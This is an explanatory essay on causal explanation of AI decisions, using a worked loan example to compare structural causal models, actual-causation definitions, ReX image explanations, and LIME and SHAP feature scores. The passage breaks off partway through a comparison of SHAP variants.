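# Causal explanation of AI decisions: what users and regulators need from it and where current methods fall short

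## What is being asked when someone asks why a model decided as it did

A causal explanation, or causal account, of an AI decision states what led to the decision and what would have changed it. Demand for such accounts grew as employers, banks and public authorities began using models that learn from past data to rank or sort people. Cavique, in *Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, lists among the troubled cases a recruiting system at Amazon that was biased against women, and COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. When such a system rejects someone, that person asks why, and a manager, a regulator or a judge may ask too. Although they all ask the same question, they often want different things.

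### A refused loan

A small example shows this. A lender looks at each applicant's income I and savings S, both in thousands. People in this population save in proportion to what they earn, with S = 0.5 × I. The lender computes a score, I + 2S, and approves anyone who scores at least 80. One applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 15, which gives a score of 30 + 2 × 15 = 60, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the automated decision is about.

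This lender's whole model fits on one line, and anybody can check the sum. Most of the difficulties with "why" still arise, so they can't all come from the complexity of modern AI.

### What moved the score, and what bears on repayment

The applicant may be asking about the lender's formula. Changing one input while holding the other fixed shows whether that input affects the output. If savings were 25 instead of 15 and income stayed the same, the score would be 80 and the lender would approve the loan. A model-level cause is an input or internal state that changes the output when it alone changes. Income and savings are both model-level causes here, and savings count twice as much as income.

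But the applicant may be asking about repayment, which the lender uses the score to predict. A fact that changes the real outcome, such as repayment, is a world-level cause, and the formula doesn't show whether savings are one. Savings may help a borrower keep paying after losing a job, or they may just be more common among cautious people, who repay because they are cautious. If caution is the cause, an applicant who borrows 10 from a cousin the day before applying will reach 80 without becoming more likely to repay, and may become less likely to, because they now owe the cousin too.

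*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes the same problem in car insurance. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so a model learns to treat a minivan as a sign of low risk. A reckless driver who buys one lowers the predicted risk but not the actual risk. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement".

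A loan model may use age only to correct other inputs that vary with age. Age then affects the output even though it has no direct relation to default. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* to argue that the usual explanation tools describe only the model, though users readily assume they describe the world too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think that what an explanation should describe depends on who is asking. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses, while a biologist who fits a model to gene data from leukaemia patients wants to understand the disease and cares very little about the model.

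Even the word "income" can mean either a person's true income or the value entered into the model, a distinction that *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) attributes to Janzing and colleagues. If a clerk types 40 into the income box and leaves savings at 15, the score is 70 and the lender still refuses. If the applicant actually gets a raise to 40 and saves like everyone else, savings rise to 20, the score is 80 and the lender approves.

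### Structural causal models and three levels of question

A structural causal model makes these differences exact. It is a set of variables with an equation for each, which fixes the variable's value from its causes. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, gives the standard definition in four parts: background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; a set of equations F, one for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. For the loan the equations are:

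- I = U₁
- S = 0.5 × I + U₂
- Score = I + 2S
- Decision = approve if Score ≥ 80, otherwise refuse

U₁ stands for whatever determines a person's income. U₂ is how far a person departs from the usual savings habit, and is zero for everyone in the example. The lender wrote the last two lines and knows them exactly. The savings line is a claim about how people behave, and it could be wrong. A line for repayment would be another, and nobody can derive it from the other four.

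An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing its equation with that value. Causal theorists write this as do(S = 25), to distinguish it from observing that S is 25. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses this distinction to sort causal questions into three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) calls association (observing), intervention, and counterfactuals (asking what would have happened).

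An observing question about the loan is what score the lender should expect if it learns only that an applicant has savings of 25. People with savings of 25 earn 50, so the answer is 100. An intervening question is what our applicant's score will be if a relative gives them 10, bringing their savings to 25. The gift leaves their income at 30, so the answer is 80, which is 20 lower for the same savings.

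The third level concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the lender would have approved this applicant if their income had been 40. The first step is to work out the background values from what actually happened, which gives U₂ = 15 − 0.5 × 30 = 0. The second is to set income to 40. The third is to run the equations forward, which gives savings of 20, a score of 80 and an approval. The first step doesn't change the result here, but it does for applicants with different background values. A thriftier applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 has a score of 70 and a U₂ of 5. With an income of 40, that person would have had savings of 25 and a score of 90, whereas the population rule alone predicts 80.

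*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past. A refused applicant usually has a question of each kind, wanting to know why they were refused and what they should do now.

Pearl's main claim about the levels is that information from a lower level does not answer questions at a higher one, however much data there is. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that this holds for almost all structural causal models. In the loan example, the lender's records contain income and savings in a fixed ratio. That fits a story in which people save half of what they earn, but it fits equally well a story in which savings come first, because people with savings can hold out for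 better-paid jobs. If savings come first, a raise to 40 leaves savings at 15 and the score at 70, and the applicant would need an income of 50 to qualify. So the advice "get your income up to 40" is right under the first story and wrong under the second, and the lender can't tell from the records which story is true.

Questions about the model are much easier to answer by experiment than questions about the world, because anyone with access to the formula can enter whatever values they like and see how the score changes.

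The word "counterfactual" causes much confusion here because it has two meanings. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) point out in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that explainable-AI researchers use "counterfactual explanation" for the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, which differs from Pearl's sense. For our applicant, such an explanation might be "savings of 25" or "an income of 50 with savings as they are". The structural causal model gives an income of 40, because it lets savings rise with income. In a similar loan example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), a counterfactual explanation puts the required salary at $100,000 and the causal calculation puts it at $85,000. A counterfactual explanation can also understate the change needed. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026),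 a lender approves when income exceeds spending by 1, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. A raise of 0.5 looks sufficient, but if spending goes up by half of every extra unit earned, the applicant needs a raise of 1.

### Explanation, persuasion and accountability

People make three different demands on a causal account. As an explanation, it has to be true and the person who asked has to understand it. As persuasion, that person has to accept it. For accountability, it has to let somebody challenge the decision or hold a person or organisation responsible for it.

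Suppose the lender replies, "Your income was too low." This explanation is misleading, since an applicant with the same income and savings of 25 gets the loan, but many applicants would accept it because it sounds like something lenders care about. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user's expectations, and asks when such tailoring becomes unethical. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the stricter view that people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the decision was made, not to be convinced that it was correct.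 A 2021 workshop page from Imperial College London instead treats persuasiveness to users as something explanations need, with manipulation as a risk.

The stricter position seems right about the loan, because an applicant can understand the decision without accepting it. Suppose the lender instead writes, "We add your income to twice your savings. You scored 60 and needed 80." This is true, and the applicant can check the arithmetic by hand. An applicant who has never missed a rent payment may understand the rule perfectly and still think it absurd, but that doesn't make the explanation defective. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model rather than push them into trusting it.

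Even the honest letter gives no reason for counting savings double. Such a reason would be a justification, which explains why the decision is right or permissible rather than what produced it. The letter also doesn't identify who could reverse the decision. Accountability requires arrangements of this kind as well as an explanation. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from Bovens, in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, insists that there is no accountability unless the forum can impose a sanction, however good the information.

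Accountability can sometimes require very little explanation. Suppose the applicant's bank statement showed savings of 25 and a clerk typed 15. An applicant who obtains the recorded inputs can point to the error and have the refusal revoked, without knowing why savings matter. This is contestation, which means showing that a past decision was wrong so that the lender revokes it. Recourse means taking steps towards a better decision in future. König and colleagues argue that contestation needs an account true to the model, while recourse needs one true to the underlying process in the world. A court would apply the "but for" test to the typing error, asking whether the harm would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. Pearl places this test at the counterfactual level. Without the error, the score would have been 80, so the error was an actual cause of the refusal, meaning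 an event that brought about this particular outcome.

### Who asks

The parties ask different questions about the same refusal. The decision subject wants to know what went wrong and what to do about it, though what people in that position ask in practice is an empirical question. The operator, here the lender and its loan officers, has to decide whether to rely on the score and answer the customer. The developer wants to know whether the double weight on savings improves the predictions or hides a bug. A regulator is likely to ask about all the decisions together, for instance whether the rule excludes some group, while a court is likely to ask about one decision and the loss that followed.

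An explanation made for one party can be useless to another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand formal, rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. Even lawyers may be unable to audit a system or make sense of raw audit data, according to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025). *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which draws on interviews with organisations, found that engineers and data scientists, not the people affected, used most explanations of individual predictions, largely to check models before release.

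### How explanation became a duty

The decisions of some early AI programs were fairly easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks that learn from data have no such rules to list. Carloni and colleagues trace the term "explainable AI" to 2004 and its popularity to a later programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Afroogh and colleagues date that programme to 2016 and credit it with popularising post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. They think the programme mainly aimed to gain users' trust. Also in 2016, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which many people read as granting a legal right to an explanation.

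Responsible AI, the broader effort to make the development and use of AI ethical and accountable, approached explanation through law and policy. Cavique counts the European right to explanation as part of this effort, and Kun names explainability among the principles that can support accountability. The research programme aimed for trust, while lawmakers and ethicists wanted someone to answer for decisions. Both turned to much the same tools, but one kind of output is unlikely to serve both aims.

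### Five views of an adequate answer

- Some researchers, Karimi among them, hold that an explanation is adequate only if it agrees with the true structural causal model of whatever the question is about.
- Others rely on feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, as the widely used methods SHAP and LIME do.
- A third group thinks it enough to state a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.
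- On a more legal and moral view, decision subjects are owed a justification and grounds for contestation, and an account of the model's workings matters only as far as it helps with these.
- The most sceptical view, which Afroogh and colleagues share in part, is that institutions should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and should test their outputs, or use models simple enough to read.

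## The view that explaining a model requires a causal model

Karimi's position paper of March 2026, which calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", contains the most ambitious version of the causal view. Researchers have published many methods for explaining AI, but they still disagree about which explanations are correct. Many of them blame the lack of a correct explanation to compare the others with. Karimi thinks one does exist, and that it comes from the structural causal model of whatever the question is about.

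### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions:

- About the data: what explains their distribution, and what underlying factors generate them?
- About the model: how does it turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- About the decision: why did the model make it for this input, and why would it have been different if the input had been different?

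The three pairs correspond to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Karimi counts an answer as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what follows from the true structural causal model.

By the sufficiency theorem, anyone with the whole true causal model can answer all six questions, provided there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes. The proof covers each question in turn. Drawing background values at random and running them through the equations reproduces the distribution of the data. The background variables and equations are the factors that generate the data. Following the equations from the inputs through intermediate variables, such as the hidden layers of a neural network, shows how the model arrives at an output. For the questions about a decision, Karimi uses the three steps from the loan example.

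The necessity theorem is the converse. Anyone whose causal model differs from the true one in a single equation, or in the distribution of the background variables, will get at least one of the six questions wrong. Karimi argues by contradiction, supposing that a wrong model gives six right answers. But a wrong model may fit the data badly. If it fits the data, it may still predict the wrong result for an intervention, and if it gets interventions right, it may still get counterfactuals wrong.

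The word "may" leaves a gap in the argument. Karimi closes it by assuming that the six questions form a "separating" family, meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the questions.

### What the necessity proof rests on

With that assumption, the proof is one line long. The wrong model differs from the true one, so it leads to a different answer on some question, and any answer that differs from the true model's is wrong by definition. The proof therefore depends on whether the assumption holds.

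Different causal models can give the same answers to every causal question. In the loan example, savings follow S = 0.5 × I + U₂, with U₂ in thousands. Someone else might write S = 0.5 × I + W/1000, where W is the same departure from the usual habit in single units. The equation and the distribution of the background variable have changed, so in the theorem's terms this is a different model. But both models give the same answers about everyone's income, savings, score and decision at all three of Pearl's levels. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) shows that, in general, two models agree on everything if the background variables of one can be translated into those of the other so that the distributions and equations match. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) had already shown that models can agree on every counterfactual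 while their full graphs differ.

Karimi defends the assumption for models that fit the same data by arguing that they must disagree about the direction of at least one causal arrow, so some intervention will distinguish them. The two savings equations are a counterexample, because they fit the same data and have the same arrows. Treating models as identical whenever they give the same answers to all six questions would repair the assumption, but the theorem would then mean only that anyone who gets every answer right has a model that gets every answer right. Requiring a correct answer about "underlying factors" to name the background variables and equations exactly doesn't help either, because it would rule out the rescaled model only by making the model itself the required answer.

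The definition of a correct answer also fixes the meaning of "if the input had been different". Karimi reads it as an intervention that sets the value from outside. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops another reading, which keeps every equation and supposes that the background conditions had been different. On Karimi's reading, someone who thinks income drives savings and someone who thinks savings drive income disagree about what the refused applicant's savings would have been with an income of 40. They agree on the backtracking reading, because whatever would have led to an income of 40 would also have led to savings of 20. Karimi's reading suits an applicant who is thinking of asking for a raise, but the necessity result depends on choosing it.

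Karimi is right, though, that a causal model can pass every available test and still be wrong about what would have happened to a particular person. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) compares two small models. In the first, Y equals a random quantity U, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whatever X is. In the second, Y equals U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. Because the curve is symmetric, both models produce the same data, and an experimenter who sets X and observes Y can't tell them apart either. But suppose X was 1 and Y was 2. If X had been −1, Y would have been 2 in the first model and −2 in the second. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) extends the point to causal models without hidden common causes in general. In these models, the causal graph and the data together determine the result of every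 intervention, but counterfactuals need further assumptions.

This matters much less for questions about the AI model itself. In the proof, Karimi worries that a hidden factor might affect both inputs and outputs, or that the outputs might cause the inputs. Those problems can arise between income and repayment, but they don't affect experiments on the lender's program, because it computes the score from the inputs alone. If the program has no random element, running it again on the same applicant with a different income even shows what score that applicant would have received.

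Karimi expects the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems define a "normative ideal", comparable to the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input under the true probabilities. No classifier makes fewer errors. Developers almost never have it, but they know what they are approximating. Karimi wants the true causal model to play the same role for explanation, giving researchers a target and a way to measure progress.

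I think the comparison only half works.

A developer can test any classifier on fresh cases and count its mistakes, so progress towards the Bayes classifier is measurable even though nobody has it. But nobody can observe what would have happened to this applicant with a higher income. The ideal can therefore serve as a benchmark for questions about the AI model and for interventions that someone can carry out, but not for individual counterfactuals about the world. Karimi also concedes that correlations may be enough for people who only want to spot patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do, which is a much weaker and more plausible claim than the theorem.

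### Causes of a particular decision

The sufficiency theorem does not determine which facts explain a decision. Someone with the true model can work out what would have happened under any change to the inputs, but answering "why did the model make this decision?" requires selecting some of those facts, and there is more than one way to select them.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Neither is a cause under the but-for test, because the lender would still have refused the applicant with only one of the two. But it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the refusal.

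The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that deals with such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and compared the three versions. In all of them, an event, or several events together, must meet three conditions to be an actual cause of an outcome:

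- AC1: The event and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: If the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly with certain other variables held fixed.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. The original and updated versions allow other variables to be set to values they didn't actually have, as long as the outcome still follows from the supposed cause under those settings. The update made this condition stricter because, under the original wording, loading a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death. The modified version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values.

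Halpern illustrates the modified version with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can hit it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it never saves the bottle, whatever facts we hold fixed.

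The versions differ on the applicant with two grounds for refusal. Under the original and updated versions, low income is a cause by itself, because we may suppose that the applicant had not defaulted, and the decision then depends on income alone. The default is a cause for the same reason. Under the modified version, we may not suppose the default away, and with it in place a higher income changes nothing. Only changing both grounds leads to approval, so the pair is the cause and each ground is only part of it. Halpern thinks this is arguably an advantage, because it distinguishes the lender's rule from one that refuses only people with both problems, where each ground is a full cause under every version. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use the modified version but count part of a cause as a cause, which would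 make each ground a cause here again.

What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Suppose the lender's program checks income first and stops at the first failure, and the causal model has a variable for "failed at the default check". For this applicant its value is "no", because the program stopped at the income check. If we hold it at "no" and raise the income, the refusal disappears. Under the modified version, low income is now the whole cause and the default isn't part of one. If the program instead runs both checks and records whether the applicant failed one or both, each ground becomes a full cause.

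Halpern analyses a forest fire with two sources, lightning and an arsonist, in the same way, and considers this an advantage because the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. Applicants may disagree. A letter that gives income as the cause is correct for the program that stops early, but an applicant who acts on it and gets a raise will be refused again. Halpern also admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. If so, even a true causal model that everybody agrees on doesn't give one correct answer to "why?"

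### Explanations that people can act on

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) starts from the premise that a useful explanation should help people learn what to change and what to leave alone. In Beckers's example, a lender approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income. People with savings of over a million also rent a safety deposit box. Having a box therefore predicts approval perfectly, but it would be absurd to advise anyone to rent one, because the box has no effect on the lender's decision.

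An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough for approval. Suppose the lender explains this by citing only income and deposit. The applicant concludes that savings don't matter and spends 20,000 of them. The total falls to 150,000, and the lender refuses. Beckers thinks this applicant "would be quite right to be upset". By contrast, savings of 45,001 are enough whatever the other values are. Beckers proposes attaching to each explanation a list of the variables that nobody may interfere with for it to hold. The lender could then tell an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 that an income of about 85,000 would have been enough, provided that savings had kept growing with income as before.

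Beckers then defines an actual cause as part of a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome, where some other value of the causal fact would not have guaranteed it. For the applicant with two grounds for refusal, low income guarantees refusal and adequate income doesn't, so low income is a cause on its own. The default is also a cause on its own, for the same reason. This result differs from the one under Halpern's modified definition, and seems more useful to an applicant who has to deal with both problems.

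The definition also has consequences for fairness. Beckers imagines a firm where either of two recruiters can reject a candidate. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Every candidate is therefore rejected whatever their religion, so religion makes no difference under a but-for test and the process looks fair. Under Beckers's definition, a religious candidate's religion is an actual cause of the rejection, through Billy. That seems the right result for anyone trying to hold the firm to account.

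All of this assumes perfect knowledge of the causal model of the world, which Beckers acknowledges is notoriously hard to get. Many methods avoid the problem by treating the inputs as causally independent. Beckers proves that under this assumption the different kinds of sufficient explanation become equivalent, as do the different kinds of counterfactual explanation and of cause, so the distinctions that protect the applicant disappear. But Beckers asks for a causal model of the world only where people will act on the explanation, and accepts feature attribution for understanding the AI model's own behaviour.

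### ReX, a tool built on actual causation

Causal independence is easier to defend for images, because covering one pixel of a photograph doesn't change the others, whereas raising someone's income tends to raise their savings. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) rely on this independence in ReX, a tool that needs no access to the classifier's internals. They treat each pixel as a variable that is either visible or masked, and the output as a variable that records whether the classification stays the same. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original classification when all other pixels are masked.

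Finding such a set exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it. The program divides the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination, and runs the classifier on each masked image. It then subdivides the rectangles that were needed to keep the classification, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. By default it does this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a ranking of pixels. It then uncovers pixels in order of rank until the classifier returns the original label.

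On ImageNet photographs with a standard classifier, ResNet50, ReX explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average and took about six seconds per image. Explanations from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, covered 4.9%, and those from LIME covered 6.5%. ReX aims for small explanations, so this size comparison favours it. On another set of images, Grad-CAM and LIME explanations fell slightly more within human-drawn outlines of the object than ReX's did.

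ReX is most useful for catching a classifier that is right for the wrong reason. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes a classifier that correctly identified a brain scan as cancerous. ReX picked out pixels in the patient's eyeball, which was a model-level cause of the classification but not a world-level cause of the tumour. Discovering this did not require a causal model of brain cancer.

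However, "sufficient" has a narrow meaning in ReX. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug" on a blank background. When they uncovered a few more pixels of the ladybug, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. In another photograph, the sufficient pixels led to the label "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Kelly and Chockler therefore also compute "complete" explanations, which are sets of pixels that are enough by themselves and whose removal changes the label. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost every masked image ReX creates is unlike the images the classifier learned from. Chockler and colleagues reply that a partly covered photograph is still a valid image. This is true when a pedestrian blocks part of a bus, but it is harder to believe when only a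 few scattered pixels remain on a black background.

Masking also doesn't help much with a negative result, because a scan classified as healthy has no tumour pixels to find. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, take the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, extract the pixel values from its ReX explanation, and shift a small patch of the healthy scan towards those values until the label flips. The altered scan may look nothing like real disease. They accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and an auditor should know if a meaningless change can flip the diagnosis.

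### Whether anyone can find the causal model

For explanations about the world, the most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to obtain the causal model. Karimi lists many difficulties. Methods of causal discovery, which infer causal structure from data, usually assume that there are no hidden common causes. They also assume "faithfulness", meaning that variables that look independent in the data have no causal connection of the corresponding kind. The model in which X flips the sign of Y violates this assumption, since X affects Y in every case but the two are not associated in the data.

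Even when the assumptions hold, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and finding the best graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. With unlimited data and computing power, several graphs often still fit equally well. For instance, the data can look the same whether X causes Z, which causes Y, or Z causes both X and Y. Karimi adds the case where X and Y both cause Z, but that case is usually distinguishable because two separate causes of a common effect are normally uncorrelated.

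Karimi grants that this replaces one hard problem with another, but argues that working on the new problem openly is better than publishing another method that nobody can evaluate. In practice, people would use partial models built from what they already know, and check how much the explanations change when the model changes a little. This reply is reasonable for the loan, because to advise an applicant about a raise, the lender needs to know roughly how savings respond to income and can ignore almost everything else about the applicant's life. It's less reassuring where hundreds of inputs affect one another and nobody can run experiments.

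### Whether people think in structural equations

Karimi also considers an objection from psychology. People understand the physical world through objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction. They wonder what would have happened if a certain object had been absent, or if someone sensible had chosen differently. Such questions are hard to express as equations over a fixed set of variables. In response, Karimi proposes grouping low-level variables into concepts that people already use, an approach called causal abstraction, and letting users refine the explanation interactively. Karimi describes this work as unfinished.

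The objection is compatible with the claim that an explanation has to agree with the causal facts to be true, but it shows that agreement is not enough. People also have to understand the explanation, and Karimi's definition doesn't require that. A complete list of equations for every pixel and unit in a network would be "accurate and complete" by that definition but would explain nothing to a patient.

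### Explanations that cite no cause

Some explanations may not be causal. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, gives the example of a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children. The explanation is that 3 doesn't divide 23, and no intervention could change that. Kasirzadeh applies the idea to Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. A list of the features that caused the rejection only partly explains it. The developers also chose to represent applicants by measurable quantities, to treat length of stay as the mark of a good employee, and to fit the model by minimising average error over past cases. Kasirzadeh argues that these structural, statistical and optimisation facts help explain the rejection, and that they raise moral questions that a list of features does not, such as why the firm considers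 only what it can measure.

A defender of the causal view can account for much of this. The firm could have chosen a different target, and Nora might then have got the job, so the choice of target is a cause of her rejection. It belongs in a causal model of how the firm built the system, though a model of the finished program would leave it out. Mathematical facts are harder to fit into a causal model. Kasirzadeh points out that the standard method for training neural networks works because its equations follow from the chain rule of calculus, and nobody can intervene on the chain rule. Such facts rarely help Nora, but a developer asking why a training method behaves as it does may need them.

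Other researchers reject Karimi's diagnosis of the field. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), which draws on an analysis of conference papers and a survey of practitioners, blames unclear problem statements, vague aims for evaluation, and the lack of a process for acting on explanations. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) propose treating explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, much as an average summarises a population. An average can be correct without a causal model, and people can still misread it badly, so on this view the main task is to work out what each number means and which questions it can be used to answer.

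## The view that feature scores explain a decision

Feature attribution uses a few numbers to summarise how a model treated one case. A refused applicant might learn that a low income took 20 points off the score and low savings took off another 20.

Lenders have practical reasons to like feature scores. Most scoring methods only need to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work on almost any model, and the lender doesn't have to switch to a simpler, less accurate one. They usually take little compute, and they produce a ranked list of factors, which is roughly what a loan officer wants when a customer asks for the main reasons for a decision. A developer can also scan thousands of these lists for an input that ranks suspiciously high.

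Feature scores are widely used in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of them used AI and that 81% of those users had some method of explaining it. The most common methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72%), and SHAP (64%), and more than half of firms used three or more methods. These figures cover every kind of AI use, including fraud detection and IT, and don't measure how many customers saw a score.

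### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

LIME, published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In its basic form, LIME recovers the lender's own rule when it is used to explain the score, with 1 point for each unit of income and 2 for each unit of savings. It may return only zeros when it is used to explain the decision, because the lender refuses every copy if they all score below 80, and no input then seems to matter. The user therefore has to choose which output to explain and how much the copies may differ from the original.

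SHAP followed in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Let v(J) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set J have the applicant's values and the others are filled in from elsewhere. With d inputs, the score of input j is:

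φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. If the inputs switch one at a time from the average applicant's values to this applicant's, the score for j is how much the output changes when j switches, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in J switch before j.

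The loan has two inputs, income and savings, which can be taken in two orders. The average applicant has an income of 50, savings of 25 and a score of 100. The refused applicant has an income of 30, savings of 15 and a score of 60.

- If income switches first, the score falls from 100 to 30 + 2 × 25 = 80. Switching savings then takes it to 60.
- If savings switch first, the score falls from 100 to 50 + 2 × 15 = 80. Switching income then takes it to 60.

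Each input takes off 20 points in both orders, so each gets a score of −20. The two scores add up to −40, the whole gap between this applicant and the average one. Researchers call this property completeness.

The computing needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs already form over a million sets. Software therefore works from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

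The meaning of −20 is clearest in models that, like this one, add up a separate term for each input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that for such models SHAP returns the applicant's term minus its average. The income term is 30 and the savings term is 2 × 15 = 30, and each has an average of 50. So −20 is how far each term puts this applicant below the average one. It isn't the value of an extra unit, since savings count double and yet the two scores are equal. The calculation doesn't use the pass mark of 80.

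We could also compare our applicant with someone who only just qualifies, instead of with the average applicant. Compared with someone who only just qualifies with an income of 30 and savings of 25, our applicant gets 0 for income and −20 for savings. If that person instead has an income of 50 and savings of 15, the scores are −20 for income and 0 for savings. All three pairs of scores are correct, so if a letter lists scores without naming the comparison, the customer has to guess which comparison was used.

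### Observed and intervened inputs

The calculation above paired an applicant's income of 30 with the average applicant's savings of 25. Nobody in this population has that combination, because everyone saves half their income. Researchers disagree about whether that matters.

The interventional version of SHAP sets some inputs to the applicant's values and fills in the rest independently, so it can combine values that rarely occur together. The conditional version fills in what people with the observed values tend to have, so it pairs an income of 30 with savings of 15. Causal Shapley values, which the 2020 paper of that name proposed, follow a causal graph. If income drives savings, setting income to 30 lowers savings to 15, but setting savings to 15 leaves income at 50.

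A second lender, which scores applicants at 2I and ignores savings, makes the differences easier to see. Because 2S equals I for everyone with the usual savings habit, each existing applicant gets the same score from both lenders. The table shows the feature scores for income, then savings, comparing the refused applicant with the average one.

| How missing inputs are filled in | Lender scoring I + 2S | Lender scoring 2I |
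|---|---|---|
| Independently (intervened) | −20, −20 | −40, 0 |
| From what is observed (conditional) | −20, −20 | −20, −20 |
| Causally, if income drives savings | −30, −10 | −40, 0 |
| Causally, if savings drive income | −10, −30 | −20, −20 |

Each intervened score measures how the program's output changes when somebody changes one entry and leaves the others alone. For the second lender, the savings score is 0, which is right because the program never reads savings.

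The conditional scores measure how much learning a fact about the applicant changes the score we should expect the lender to give. Learning that savings are 15 reveals that income is 30, so savings get −20 for the second lender too. A customer who took this as advice and saved more would not raise their score with that lender.

The third row describes the effects of changes made in the world. Setting income to 30 first also reduces savings, which lowers the score by 40 points in total. If savings are already set to 15, setting income to 30 lowers the score by only 20. The average is −30, of which income contributes −20 directly and −10 through savings.

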